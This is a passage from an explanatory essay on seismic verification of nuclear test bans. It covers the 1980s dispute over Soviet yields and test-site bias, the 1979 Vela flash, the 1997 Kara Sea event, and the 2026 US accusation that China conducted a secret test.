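Two other groups, led by Georgia Tech and the University of Tennessee, each receive up to $5 million a year under 2024 awards. Nuclear News' *NNSA grants nonproliferation-related funds to two university consortia* (2024) lists developing a workforce for the national laboratories among the aims. Jeff Chamberlin, who led NNSA's nonproliferation work, said in an agency announcement that universities develop a concept and the laboratories then refine and test it. One doctoral student, Jihye Jeon of Princeton, won a prize in 2025 for work with PNNL and another laboratory on fissile-material measurements that can be authenticated.

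A fourth programme, on nuclear forensics, offered up to $25 million in 2026. NJIT's copy of the funding notice, *Consortium for Nuclear Forensics*, includes seismology and infrasound for estimating yields and describes the training of technical staff as a secondary benefit.

These sums are fairly small by historical standards. The $6 million a year that ARPA gave university seismology would be worth roughly $20 million to $50 million today, depending on the year of the funding. The Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Tennessee groups together receive about $15 million a year for a much wider range of nuclear research, although universities can compete for other grants.

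Irregular funding can also reduce the number of students. Nuclear News' *DOE announces $5.9M for university research* reports that the Energy Department's 2025 awards for nuclear energy research came late, and that some universities admitted fewer students because they did not know whether they could pay them. That programme is separate from the monitoring consortia, but doctoral students in both depend on multi-year grants.

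Security clearances limit the supply of experts after training. The United States normally grants them only to its citizens, so a foreign student can learn the open methods at a university but usually cannot work at AFTAC or do secret work at a national laboratory. Citizens must wait for a government investigation before they can start. It is hard to tell from grant totals how many trained people the monitoring agencies lose at this stage.

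## Could government-funded seismologists contradict the government?

They could, and in the 1980s several did so in print. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Seismologists at universities, the US Geological Survey and a nuclear weapons laboratory disagreed about the accusation, and the critics among them argued that the official method overestimated the size of Soviet tests. Their argument was sound, and in 1986 the government moved its estimates closer to theirs. Officials still maintained the accusation, and softened it only in 1990.

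The two governments signed the treaty in July 1974. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that US officials had considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons before Defense Secretary Schlesinger insisted on 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three. The paper is a critics' account. Gregory van der Vink had directed a congressional study that disputed the official position, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that put seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Both countries observed the 150-kiloton limit from 1976, although the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. An understanding attached to the treaty excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

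### Why one magnitude means two yields

Body-wave magnitude, written mb, comes from the P-wave. A seismologist measures the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds (A, in nanometres) and the length of one cycle of the wave (T, in seconds), then calculates log(A/T), adds a correction for distance and averages the result over many stations. To turn the magnitude into a yield, the seismologist uses the relation

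mb = a + b log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold rise in yield. Seismologists find a and b by fitting a line to explosions whose yields they know. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote the Nevada and Kazakhstan formulas that gave a fourfold difference in yield for a small explosion. Near the treaty limit, at a magnitude of 6.1, the difference is about threefold:

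- Nevada (mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y): log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so Y is about 490 kilotons
- Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan (mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y): log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so Y is about 160 kilotons

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, attributes the difference to the rock deep beneath each site. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock under its test site is hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the P-wave's energy. The old, cold, solid rock under Semipalatinsk transmits the waves strongly. By the two formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion registers about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan, a gap seismologists call test-site bias.

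The Americans had seen the effect in Alaska, where the deep rock is also cool. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion there called Longshot, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

In the 1980s, before anyone had published the Semipalatinsk formula, Western seismologists knew the yields of only a few Soviet explosions. They therefore estimated the bias by other means, subtracted it from the Soviet magnitude and applied the Nevada formula to the result. The size of this correction largely decided whether the Soviet Union appeared to have exceeded the treaty limit on yields.

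| Bias subtracted from a magnitude of 6.1 | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| None | 490 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 180 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 140 kilotons |

The US government kept the constants in its own formula secret, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem.

### The correction of 1977

Scientists had published evidence of the bias before the treaty existed. In the early 1970s, Jack Evernden and others demonstrated it in studies done within the Defense Department, which cleared them for publication. According to *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), the government refused to accept the conclusions.

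When the limit took effect in spring 1976, AFTAC therefore began reporting Soviet tests far above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 AFTAC's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction but recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. They say the government set it "by bureaucratic fiat" and never explained why.

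Such caution is reasonable in an agency whose job is to catch violations. But the correction applied to every Soviet test, so estimates for lawful explosions near the 150-kiloton limit repeatedly came out well above it, which looked like a pattern of cheating.

Some conservatives thought the correction was political in the opposite direction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced "path bias" to bring tests of about 300 kilotons under the limit and avoid challenging Moscow. But Longshot and the Defense Department studies had shown the effect years before Carter took office, which weakens this claim.

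The public learned the secret estimates from a leak. In a Washington Post column, *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats On Test Ban*, Anderson (1982) reported at least 11 apparent breaches since 1978 and gave figures for two tests. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and colleagues later used public earthquake catalogues and a bias of 0.35 to estimate the yields of what were evidently the same two tests.

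| Test | Leaked secret estimate | Estimate from public data |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 350 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| 4 July 1982 | 260 kilotons | 158 kilotons |

Anderson also reported that the Soviets had doubled the size of their blasts after the United States secretly changed its method, and that intelligence experts suspected a high-level leak to the Kremlin. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions a simpler explanation, that the Soviets may have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site.

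### The seismologists' evidence

Sykes instead used surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so their size depends much less on the test site. In 1984 Sykes and Ines Cifuentes published *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*. They calculated yields from surface waves for Kazakh tests that had released little natural stress from the surrounding rock, since such a release distorts the waves. They then used those yields to calibrate the body-wave magnitudes of other tests. By this method, the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, close to the legal limit of 150 kilotons. People who alleged cheating had claimed 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. One would expect yields to cluster this way if weapons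 designers were working up to the limit.

Evernden, by then at the US Geological Survey, relied partly on Soviet publications. Soviet seismological bulletins had for decades printed the arrival times of P-waves at several stations, including one at Semipalatinsk. Hot rock both slows and weakens P-waves, so their arrival times indicate how much weakening to expect. From these times Evernden calculated a bias of 0.45 ± 0.02.

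The critics didn't agree on the exact figures. Sykes's group put the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976 to 1986 at 140 to 176 kilotons from P-waves alone, averaging about 153. Evernden and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, used a larger bias with a different Nevada formula and still got 155 to 195 kilotons for the largest tests, averaging about 175. They suspected a remaining error in the seismology and argued that the Soviets would have gained no technical advantage by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. These estimates could support a claim of small violations, but not of 300-kiloton tests.

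### Was the official method too uncertain?

Officials had a better case when they said seismology was imprecise. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, describes the view that distant seismic stations could not estimate yields accurately enough to verify the treaty. The government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the testing negotiations, told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300.

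A 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. If the errors are random, the chance of two such tests both measuring that low is about one in 1,600, so a government planning a series of illegal tests could not count on consistently low readings.

A wrong bias correction is more serious because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, and nobody can detect it without explosions of known yield. The treaty's protocol provided for an exchange of such data after ratification, including the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. The Senate held back from ratifying partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, so until June 1988 the Americans lacked the data that would have improved the measurements. However, the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

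### Who paid the critics, and what had they seen?

| Person or institution | Employer | Access to secret data | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn Sykes | Columbia University | Estimates came from public data | The largest tests fitted the limit |
| Jack Evernden | US Geological Survey | Did early studies within the Defense Department | The bias was about 0.45 |
| Charles Archambeau | University of Colorado | Published in open journals with Evernden | Monitors could identify much smaller tests than most experts thought |
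| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Energy Department | Yes | No evidence of cheating |
| Robert Barker | Defense Department | Yes | Seismic uncertainty could hide serious violations |
| William Burns | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Yes | Violations were "likely" |

Livermore's view deserves the most weight because the laboratory knew the secret estimates and, as a designer of nuclear weapons, had an interest in continued testing. In a letter that Marsh published in 1983, Michael May of Livermore wrote that internal laboratory documents reported no evidence that the Soviets had broken the treaty. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, repeated this to Congress in 1985. In 1987 Milo Nordyke, who led its treaty verification programme, testified in open session that the spread of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

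Sykes contradicted the official estimates of Soviet yields even though university seismology had relied on Pentagon funding since VELA Uniform. Years later, in 1990, a military contract still paid Columbia for another study of Soviet yields.

### The method changes and the accusation stays

In 1986 the CIA concluded that the government had been exaggerating Soviet yields and adopted a method that lowered the estimates, according to the New York Times report *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* (Gordon, 1986). In August 1985 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs (1985) and the House intelligence committee had asked the CIA's director for copies of the studies on estimating yields.

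Paul Richards, a Columbia geophysicist who had reviewed the available information, testified to the House intelligence committee in May 1986. Censors removed some words from the released transcript, and Evernden and Marsh had to guess them. Richards appears to have said that the government's revision had essentially adopted the main conclusion of Evernden's 1977 report.

The president's report to Congress in March 1987 nevertheless found again that several Soviet tests were a likely violation. In June 1988 Burns, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the "totality of evidence" had strengthened the finding. Some of that evidence may have been secret, and critics could not examine it. But a Defense Intelligence Agency panel had judged seismic data the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields, so any other evidence was presumably weaker. When a congressional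 committee asked for the reasoning, Burns in effect treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt. He replied that the United States called violations likely because it could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying.

In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment published its study, which the two intelligence committees and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had requested. Its advisory panel included the former CIA director William Colby, staff from Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, and Sykes and Richards. AFTAC's head of evaluation took part in the workshops. People who knew the secret system therefore worked on the same report as its public critics, although the office took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

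It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the bias correction. When it applied the same method to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit. This is normal measurement scatter, since about half of the tests a country conducts at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher.

The study also showed that combining independent methods could reduce the uncertainty without new instruments. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n. Three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. In Nevada, Pentagon researchers combined P-waves, surface waves and Lg waves, which travel trapped in the Earth's crust, and got a factor of 1.33. The study estimated that the same approach would give 1.5 to 1.6 at the Soviet site, and 1.3 if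 the two countries calibrated it with explosions of known yield.

### Seismic stations near the Soviet site

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Council funded the project, and a team from the University of California at San Diego ran it. The US government had given up an earlier chance to put a station in the Soviet Union. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, American negotiators proposed a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted. Washington then decided it could not supply the equipment, because it had tightened technology exports after the invasion of Afghanistan.

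The Soviets had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so at first the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. They were still useful for studying how seismic waves travelled through the region. The Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size, including three of 9 to 20 tons in September 1987, and a station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of about ten tons.

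In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the Geological Survey install 12 permanent stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 the administration told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that such stations "would serve no practical purpose". By then IRIS, a consortium of American universities, had joined the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy in a programme to install about 20 stations.

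### The Joint Verification Experiment

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the explosion. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lower a cable into it. As the shock wave expands, it crushes and short-circuits more of the cable. Instruments at the surface record how fast this happens, and a larger explosion crushes the cable faster.

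When President Reagan invited Soviet scientists to examine the method in March 1986, an official said its accuracy had been checked in at least 100 tests (*U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests*, Los Angeles Times). According to van der Vink and Paine, only four experiments had used the cable in a separate hole, as a foreign inspector would have to. They add that an error of one metre in the distance to the device changes a 150-kiloton estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also requires the testing country's cooperation, so it cannot detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a test ban inside the government saw this as an advantage because it used up negotiating time. But the government was divided, and *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute* (Gordon, 1986) had reported that the CIA and the Energy Department objected to a tentative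 administration plan for monitoring tests.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada explosion, above the treaty limit. The American negotiator said the true yield was clearly below the limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The CORRTEX result exceeded the limit by no more than the method's claimed uncertainty, but the same was true of the seismic estimates for Soviet tests that the US government called likely violations.

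The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated its yield as 113 kilotons from existing calibration curves. The US government would not publish the on-site result or the yields the Soviets had supplied for five earlier tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council and a lawyers' group sued for their release. Thomas Cochran of the Council testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had said Moscow wanted to release the experiment's data and the Americans had refused. The former US negotiator replied that the two sides had never agreed on release. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

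Soviet scientists had meanwhile published the yields of many of their tests in a journal. A seismic array in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four recent ones, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. Later calculations put the largest explosion at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site used for the biggest tests, at 193 kilotons, in July 1973, before the treaty.

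### Pressure on the dissenters

Officials ignored, censored and disparaged their critics, but there is little sign that they punished them. Van der Vink and Paine had every reason to report a cancelled grant or a withdrawn clearance, but they describe neither. Evernden and Marsh kept government-funded jobs while accusing the government of error in *Physics Today*, though they added that their views were not their employers'.

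Administration witnesses called the Office of Technology Assessment's study "flawed" and told Congress that nobody should use it to challenge the negotiations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for technical evidence and got none. In a foreword to the printed hearing, the committee's chairman objected to the unsupported charges.

It is harder to tell whether anyone inside AFTAC objected, because an objection would probably have stayed secret. Its review panel accepted that there was a bias, and several government-supported panels later urged a larger correction, but the public critics all worked elsewhere.

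### What made dissent possible

Seismologists could contradict the government mainly because their data were open. Sykes could recalculate a Soviet yield because the International Seismological Centre and the Geological Survey published magnitudes and the US government had declassified some Nevada yields. No outsider could have checked a claim based on a satellite photograph of a missile silo in the same way. Foreign scientists could use the data too. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), a Norwegian and a British seismologist, estimated yields for all the reported explosions at Shagan River from 1965 to 1988.

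It also helped that no single agency controlled the money. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Geological Survey, Congress and a private environmental group all funded relevant work, for different purposes. University posts probably made public criticism safer, but they weren't essential, since Evernden, Marsh and the Livermore scientists had none. Sykes, who did have one, was still at Columbia in 1997, when he disputed leaked claims of a Russian nuclear test in the Arctic (Sykes, 1997, in *Anatomy of a False Alarm*).

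Even so, the government did not revise its 1977 correction until 1986. The bias was public knowledge, but the government's correction for it was secret, so a newspaper reader who saw "350 kilotons" in 1982 could not tell that the figure depended on a disputed subtraction. Outsiders could do little more than show that the subtraction was wrong, because only the government could change it.

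## Are classified findings believed when outsiders cannot check them?

A secret finding that a country has tested a nuclear weapon has often met disbelief, sometimes from the government's own advisers. In the three cases below, US officials suspected a foreign test based on evidence that outsiders could only partly see. Public seismic records disproved the suspicion in 1997. In 1979 and 2026 there was not enough public evidence to prove or disprove a test.

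| | Flash off southern Africa, 1979 | Kara Sea event, 1997 | Lop Nur event of 2020, announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The satellite's readings and most studies of them | Intelligence on activity at the Russian test site | Any evidence beyond one seismic signal |
| Public | Leaks, then an edited report by a White House panel | Records from open seismic stations | Time, magnitude and recording station |
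| Who doubted a test | The White House panel | University seismologists | Independent seismologists in several countries |
| Outcome | No official change; later analysis favours a test | The government dropped the suspicion | Unresolved |

### The double flash of 1979

An atmospheric nuclear explosion flashes twice. The first flash lasts about a millisecond. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it is opaque and hides the fireball. The light returns for a fraction of a second once the shock has expanded and cooled. The US satellite Vela 6911, orbiting about 108,000 kilometres up, carried two light sensors called bhangmeters to look for this pattern.

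On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash. Its sensors covered the southern tip of Africa, parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans, and a little of Antarctica. Vela satellites had recorded 41 such flashes before, and according to the National Security Archive, later data had confirmed that all of them were nuclear explosions.

The two sensors were not equally sensitive, but the ratio between their readings should have been the same for every explosion. This time, the ratio differed from the expected value during the second flash. Other US satellites with light sensors had recorded nothing. AFTAC sent aircraft to look for radioactive debris, and the CIA collected leaves from trees in the region, apparently without result.

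Officials at first assumed that the flash was a test, most likely by South Africa. A National Security Council paper of 22 October discussed possible United Nations sanctions and how the event would affect public confidence that governments could verify a complete test ban. The White House therefore had reasons to hope for another explanation.

President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, set up a group of outside experts under Jack Ruina, a former head of ARPA. Its members included the physicists Richard Garwin, Luis Alvarez and Wolfgang Panofsky. The panel saw secret data, met three times and reported in May 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it did not rule one out. It proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off particles, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. This would explain why the sensors' readings differed, since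 particles drifting past at close range could look different to each sensor, while a flash on Earth should not.

Many government and contractor analysts disagreed. The CIA put the probability of a nuclear test at 90 per cent or more. Donald Kerr, who chaired a separate panel of nuclear experts for the Director of Central Intelligence, later told the journalist Seymour Hersh, "We had no doubt it was a bomb." The censors blacked out the panel's entire discussion before releasing its report. A contractor for AFTAC also thought a nuclear explosion much more likely than any alternative and found serious flaws in the meteoroid theory.

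Two analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that the chance of a single meteoroid producing the signal was less than one in a hundred billion. That figure covers only one explanation. To conclude that the flash was a bomb, the analysts also had to exclude other kinds of impact and a fault in a ten-year-old satellite. SRI International, the research institute whose calculations they used, had not had time to study other meteoroid models. Sandia National Laboratories argued from laser tests of the sensors that a fault could not explain the mismatch.

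When the New York Times and the Washington Post reported on the Defense Intelligence Agency's study in 1980, the White House released the Ruina report with few deletions. The public could then read almost all of the argument against a nuclear test, while most of the evidence for one stayed secret. The Naval Research Laboratory had also concluded that the signal most probably came from a nuclear explosion, but its study was still classified when the National Security Archive published a collection of documents on the signal in 2006.

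Critics of the Ruina panel have often suspected it of giving Carter the answer he needed, but its members were eminent scientists with little to gain from that, and the mismatch they relied on was real. Garwin was still defending the panel's judgement decades later. Carter, however, seems to have leaned towards thinking there had been a test. In his published diary for 27 February 1980, three months before the panel reported, he mentioned a growing belief among his scientists that Israel had conducted a test in the ocean off southern Africa.

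De Geer and Wright, who had disagreed about parts of the North Korean case, re-examined the flash together in two articles in 2017 and 2018, using documents the government had since declassified. They found a similar mismatch in the second flash of every confirmed explosion that the Vela satellites had recorded, although it usually began later. An ageing satellite could explain the early start. They also argued that most debris from a meteoroid strike would have flown away from the sensors' field of view.

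De Geer and Wright's second article examined an old report of radioactive iodine-131 in the thyroids of sheep slaughtered in Melbourne in November 1979. The iodine fitted the likely path of fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. They also relied on underwater sound recordings, but knew of these only through letters and papers describing reports that were still secret. Their work makes a test the better explanation. No government has admitted to one, and nobody outside the US government has been able to check the Naval Research Laboratory's analysis.

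### The Kara Sea event of 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded an event slightly above magnitude 3 near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Russia and the United States had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty less than a year before. American intelligence had noticed activity at the test site that month. On 28 August the Washington Times reported that officials suspected a nuclear test, and the administration confirmed that it was asking Russia about an event with explosive characteristics. Russia said the event was an earthquake.

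University seismologists could examine the claim without the government's data because open stations in northern Europe had recorded the waves. Several groups used these recordings to place the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. The location alone was strong evidence against a test, because Russia would have needed a ship or platform to drill a hole for the device in the seabed, and American satellites watched those waters closely.

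The shape of the signal also pointed to an earthquake. A station at Kevo in northern Finland had recorded the Soviet Union's last nuclear test, at Novaya Zemlya in October 1990. In *Nature*, Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University compared that recording with the one from 1997. The 1990 explosion had produced strong P-waves and weak S-waves, as explosions usually do, while the 1997 event had produced strong S-waves. A smaller shock in the same area a few hours later looked like an aftershock.

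Officials took longer to change their minds. They still suspected a Russian nuclear test when President Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate on 22 September, and its opponents could cite the suspicion as evidence that Russia was already cheating. The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence. The panel concluded that the seismic event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site, and the government dropped the claim in early November.

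The secret intelligence probably made the mistake easier. The activity at the test site was real, but it led officials to read an ambiguous signal as an explosion. The open records showed that this event was not a nuclear test, but they could not show what the Russians had been doing at the site.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, the cavity method RAND described in 1959, and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. A 2019 State Department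 report had only expressed concerns.

China called the charge groundless and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before accusing China.

The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. It said the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. According to NPR, Jeffrey Lewis, who had helped to find the Chinese missile silos in 2021, also searched public seismic data for that day and found no sign of an explosion near the test site.

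On 17 February the US government gave details that others could check. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research institute, that the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. The station belongs to the treaty's own network and is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

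The treaty organisation issued a second statement that day. It had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at the time of the alleged test, but they were far below 500 tonnes and the data could not show what had caused them. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned these events eleven days earlier. The two statements are compatible, since in the first the organisation denied only that anything had looked like a test. But most readers would have taken that to mean the network had detected nothing.

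#### What the seismologists found

The organisation published positions for the two events, 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E, which are about 60 kilometres apart. Osugi puts both more than 100 kilometres from the test site, but *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German research institute SWP, places the event beneath the site. SWP interprets the 12-second gap as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity. The collapse should occur where the explosion did, so this interpretation requires a large error in the published positions. Such an error is possible because so few stations recorded the event.

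NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal independently. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern when only one good station records them, because that station may lie in a direction in which the earthquake sends out little S-wave energy. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

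Christopher Wright said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that the published information did not establish that the signal came from an explosion, that it was nuclear, or even that it came from the Chinese test site. He thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused it.

The seismologist Ivan Kitov made the most thorough open search. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examined the treaty network's own recordings for 21 to 23 June. The treaty organisation's standard catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4, so it misses many smaller events. Kitov used recordings of 76 known events as templates to search for weaker signals with a similar shape, a method that can lower the detection threshold about tenfold.

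The search found 30 events in the region over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, and most were in places with a history of activity, which suggests mining and other industrial blasting. Kitov did not single out the 09:18 event. The method finds signals that resemble its templates, so it could miss an explosion in a new place. Analysts would also need to review the 30 events, because a computer identified them.

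#### How large could the explosion have been?

Any estimate of yield depends on whether China decoupled the explosion. Yeaw suggested about 10 tons for a nuclear explosion or 5 tons for a conventional one, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. NORSAR's range was 3 to 15 tonnes. Liang cites a 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so these are the relevant factors. Applying them to NORSAR's range gives a true yield of:

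- 3 × 20 = 60 tonnes at the low end
- 15 × 40 = 600 tonnes at the high end

The difference affects what China could have learned. According to the same study, explosions below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield fission devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve weapon designs.

SWP uses the 10-ton estimate to calculate a yield of 200 to 400 tons. It argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. The argument is partly circular, since the larger figure assumes a cavity built to hide the explosion, and the main reason to assume a cavity is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without the cavity, the signal fits an ordinary chemical blast of a few tons.

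A hidden test in hard rock might also have leaked radioactive xenon, which a thick salt deposit would contain better, as Kitov points out. Nobody has announced finding any. The United States has aircraft that sample the air for such traces but has not said whether they found anything in 2020.

#### Where the dispute stands

The US government may know more than it has published. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic data. UNITED24 Media, citing a Washington Post report of 9 March, wrote that American intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very small tests at Lop Nur in recent years. That would explain Yeaw's confidence, but outsiders cannot assess the underlying evidence. No other government had confirmed the allegation when Yeaw spoke, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the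 Polish research institute PISM.

Commercial satellite images have not settled the matter either. Rodgers and Bermudez found in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that images of the site neither supported nor disproved the American claim. Other analysts have seen new tunnels and drilling rigs there, but the American and Russian test sites have had construction too, and the United States uses its tunnels for experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

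China has data that could help. Its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners, and stations near Lop Nur would probably locate the event well enough to show whether it was at the test site. Richards has urged seismologists to encourage China to release the relevant records. But contact between Chinese and American scientists has become riskier. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, had been detained in China since November 2024 on spying charges, according to supporters and a US senator quoted by Valerio and McCarthy (2026) in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*.

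In August 2026 SWP judged the seismic evidence inconclusive but thought Germany should take the accusation seriously, partly because China had offered no convincing alternative explanation. It accepted that the United States might have good reasons to protect its sources, but noted that more disclosure would help. Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* that the US government set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. The experiment may help with future cases, but it cannot add to the seismic data recorded in June 2020.

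### How small an event can outsiders judge?

The Kara Sea event was only about half a magnitude unit larger than the 2020 event. The main difference was the number of good open stations nearby. Northern Europe had several, one of which had also recorded a nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. For the 2020 event, NORSAR had one good station several hundred kilometres away.

Whether outsiders can check a claim also depends on the size of the event. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur produced waves roughly a hundred times as strong as those of the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings of it from across central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that it looked more like the earthquakes. China's ten tests from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood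 Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). If China had secretly repeated one of those tests, open data would very probably have exposed it.

For much smaller events, detecting a signal is easier than explaining it. Liang quotes two specialists at Livermore who wrote in 2020 that templates from known test sites might reveal explosions of a few tons or less. An analyst could tell from such a detection that something had happened near an old test site, but not whether it was nuclear. Proving that it was nuclear takes radioactive gas, intelligence from inside the programme or an on-site inspection, which the treaty does not yet allow.

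Outsiders can check less when a seismic event is small, so the government bears more of the burden of proof. The government can also exploit this, because outsiders would expose a false claim about a magnitude 5 event within days, while a false claim about a magnitude 2.75 event could survive for years. The same is true of a false denial by China.

### Secret findings that proved right

Doubt about secret evidence can be misplaced. When President Truman announced in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, he did not say how the United States knew. Some Americans doubted the announcement, and the Soviet news agency suggested that foreigners had noticed large-scale blasting on construction sites. The finding was correct, and it was based on debris samples the Air Force had collected.

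In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outwards, and this one was deep inland. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. It let a group of American congressmen visit in 1987, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

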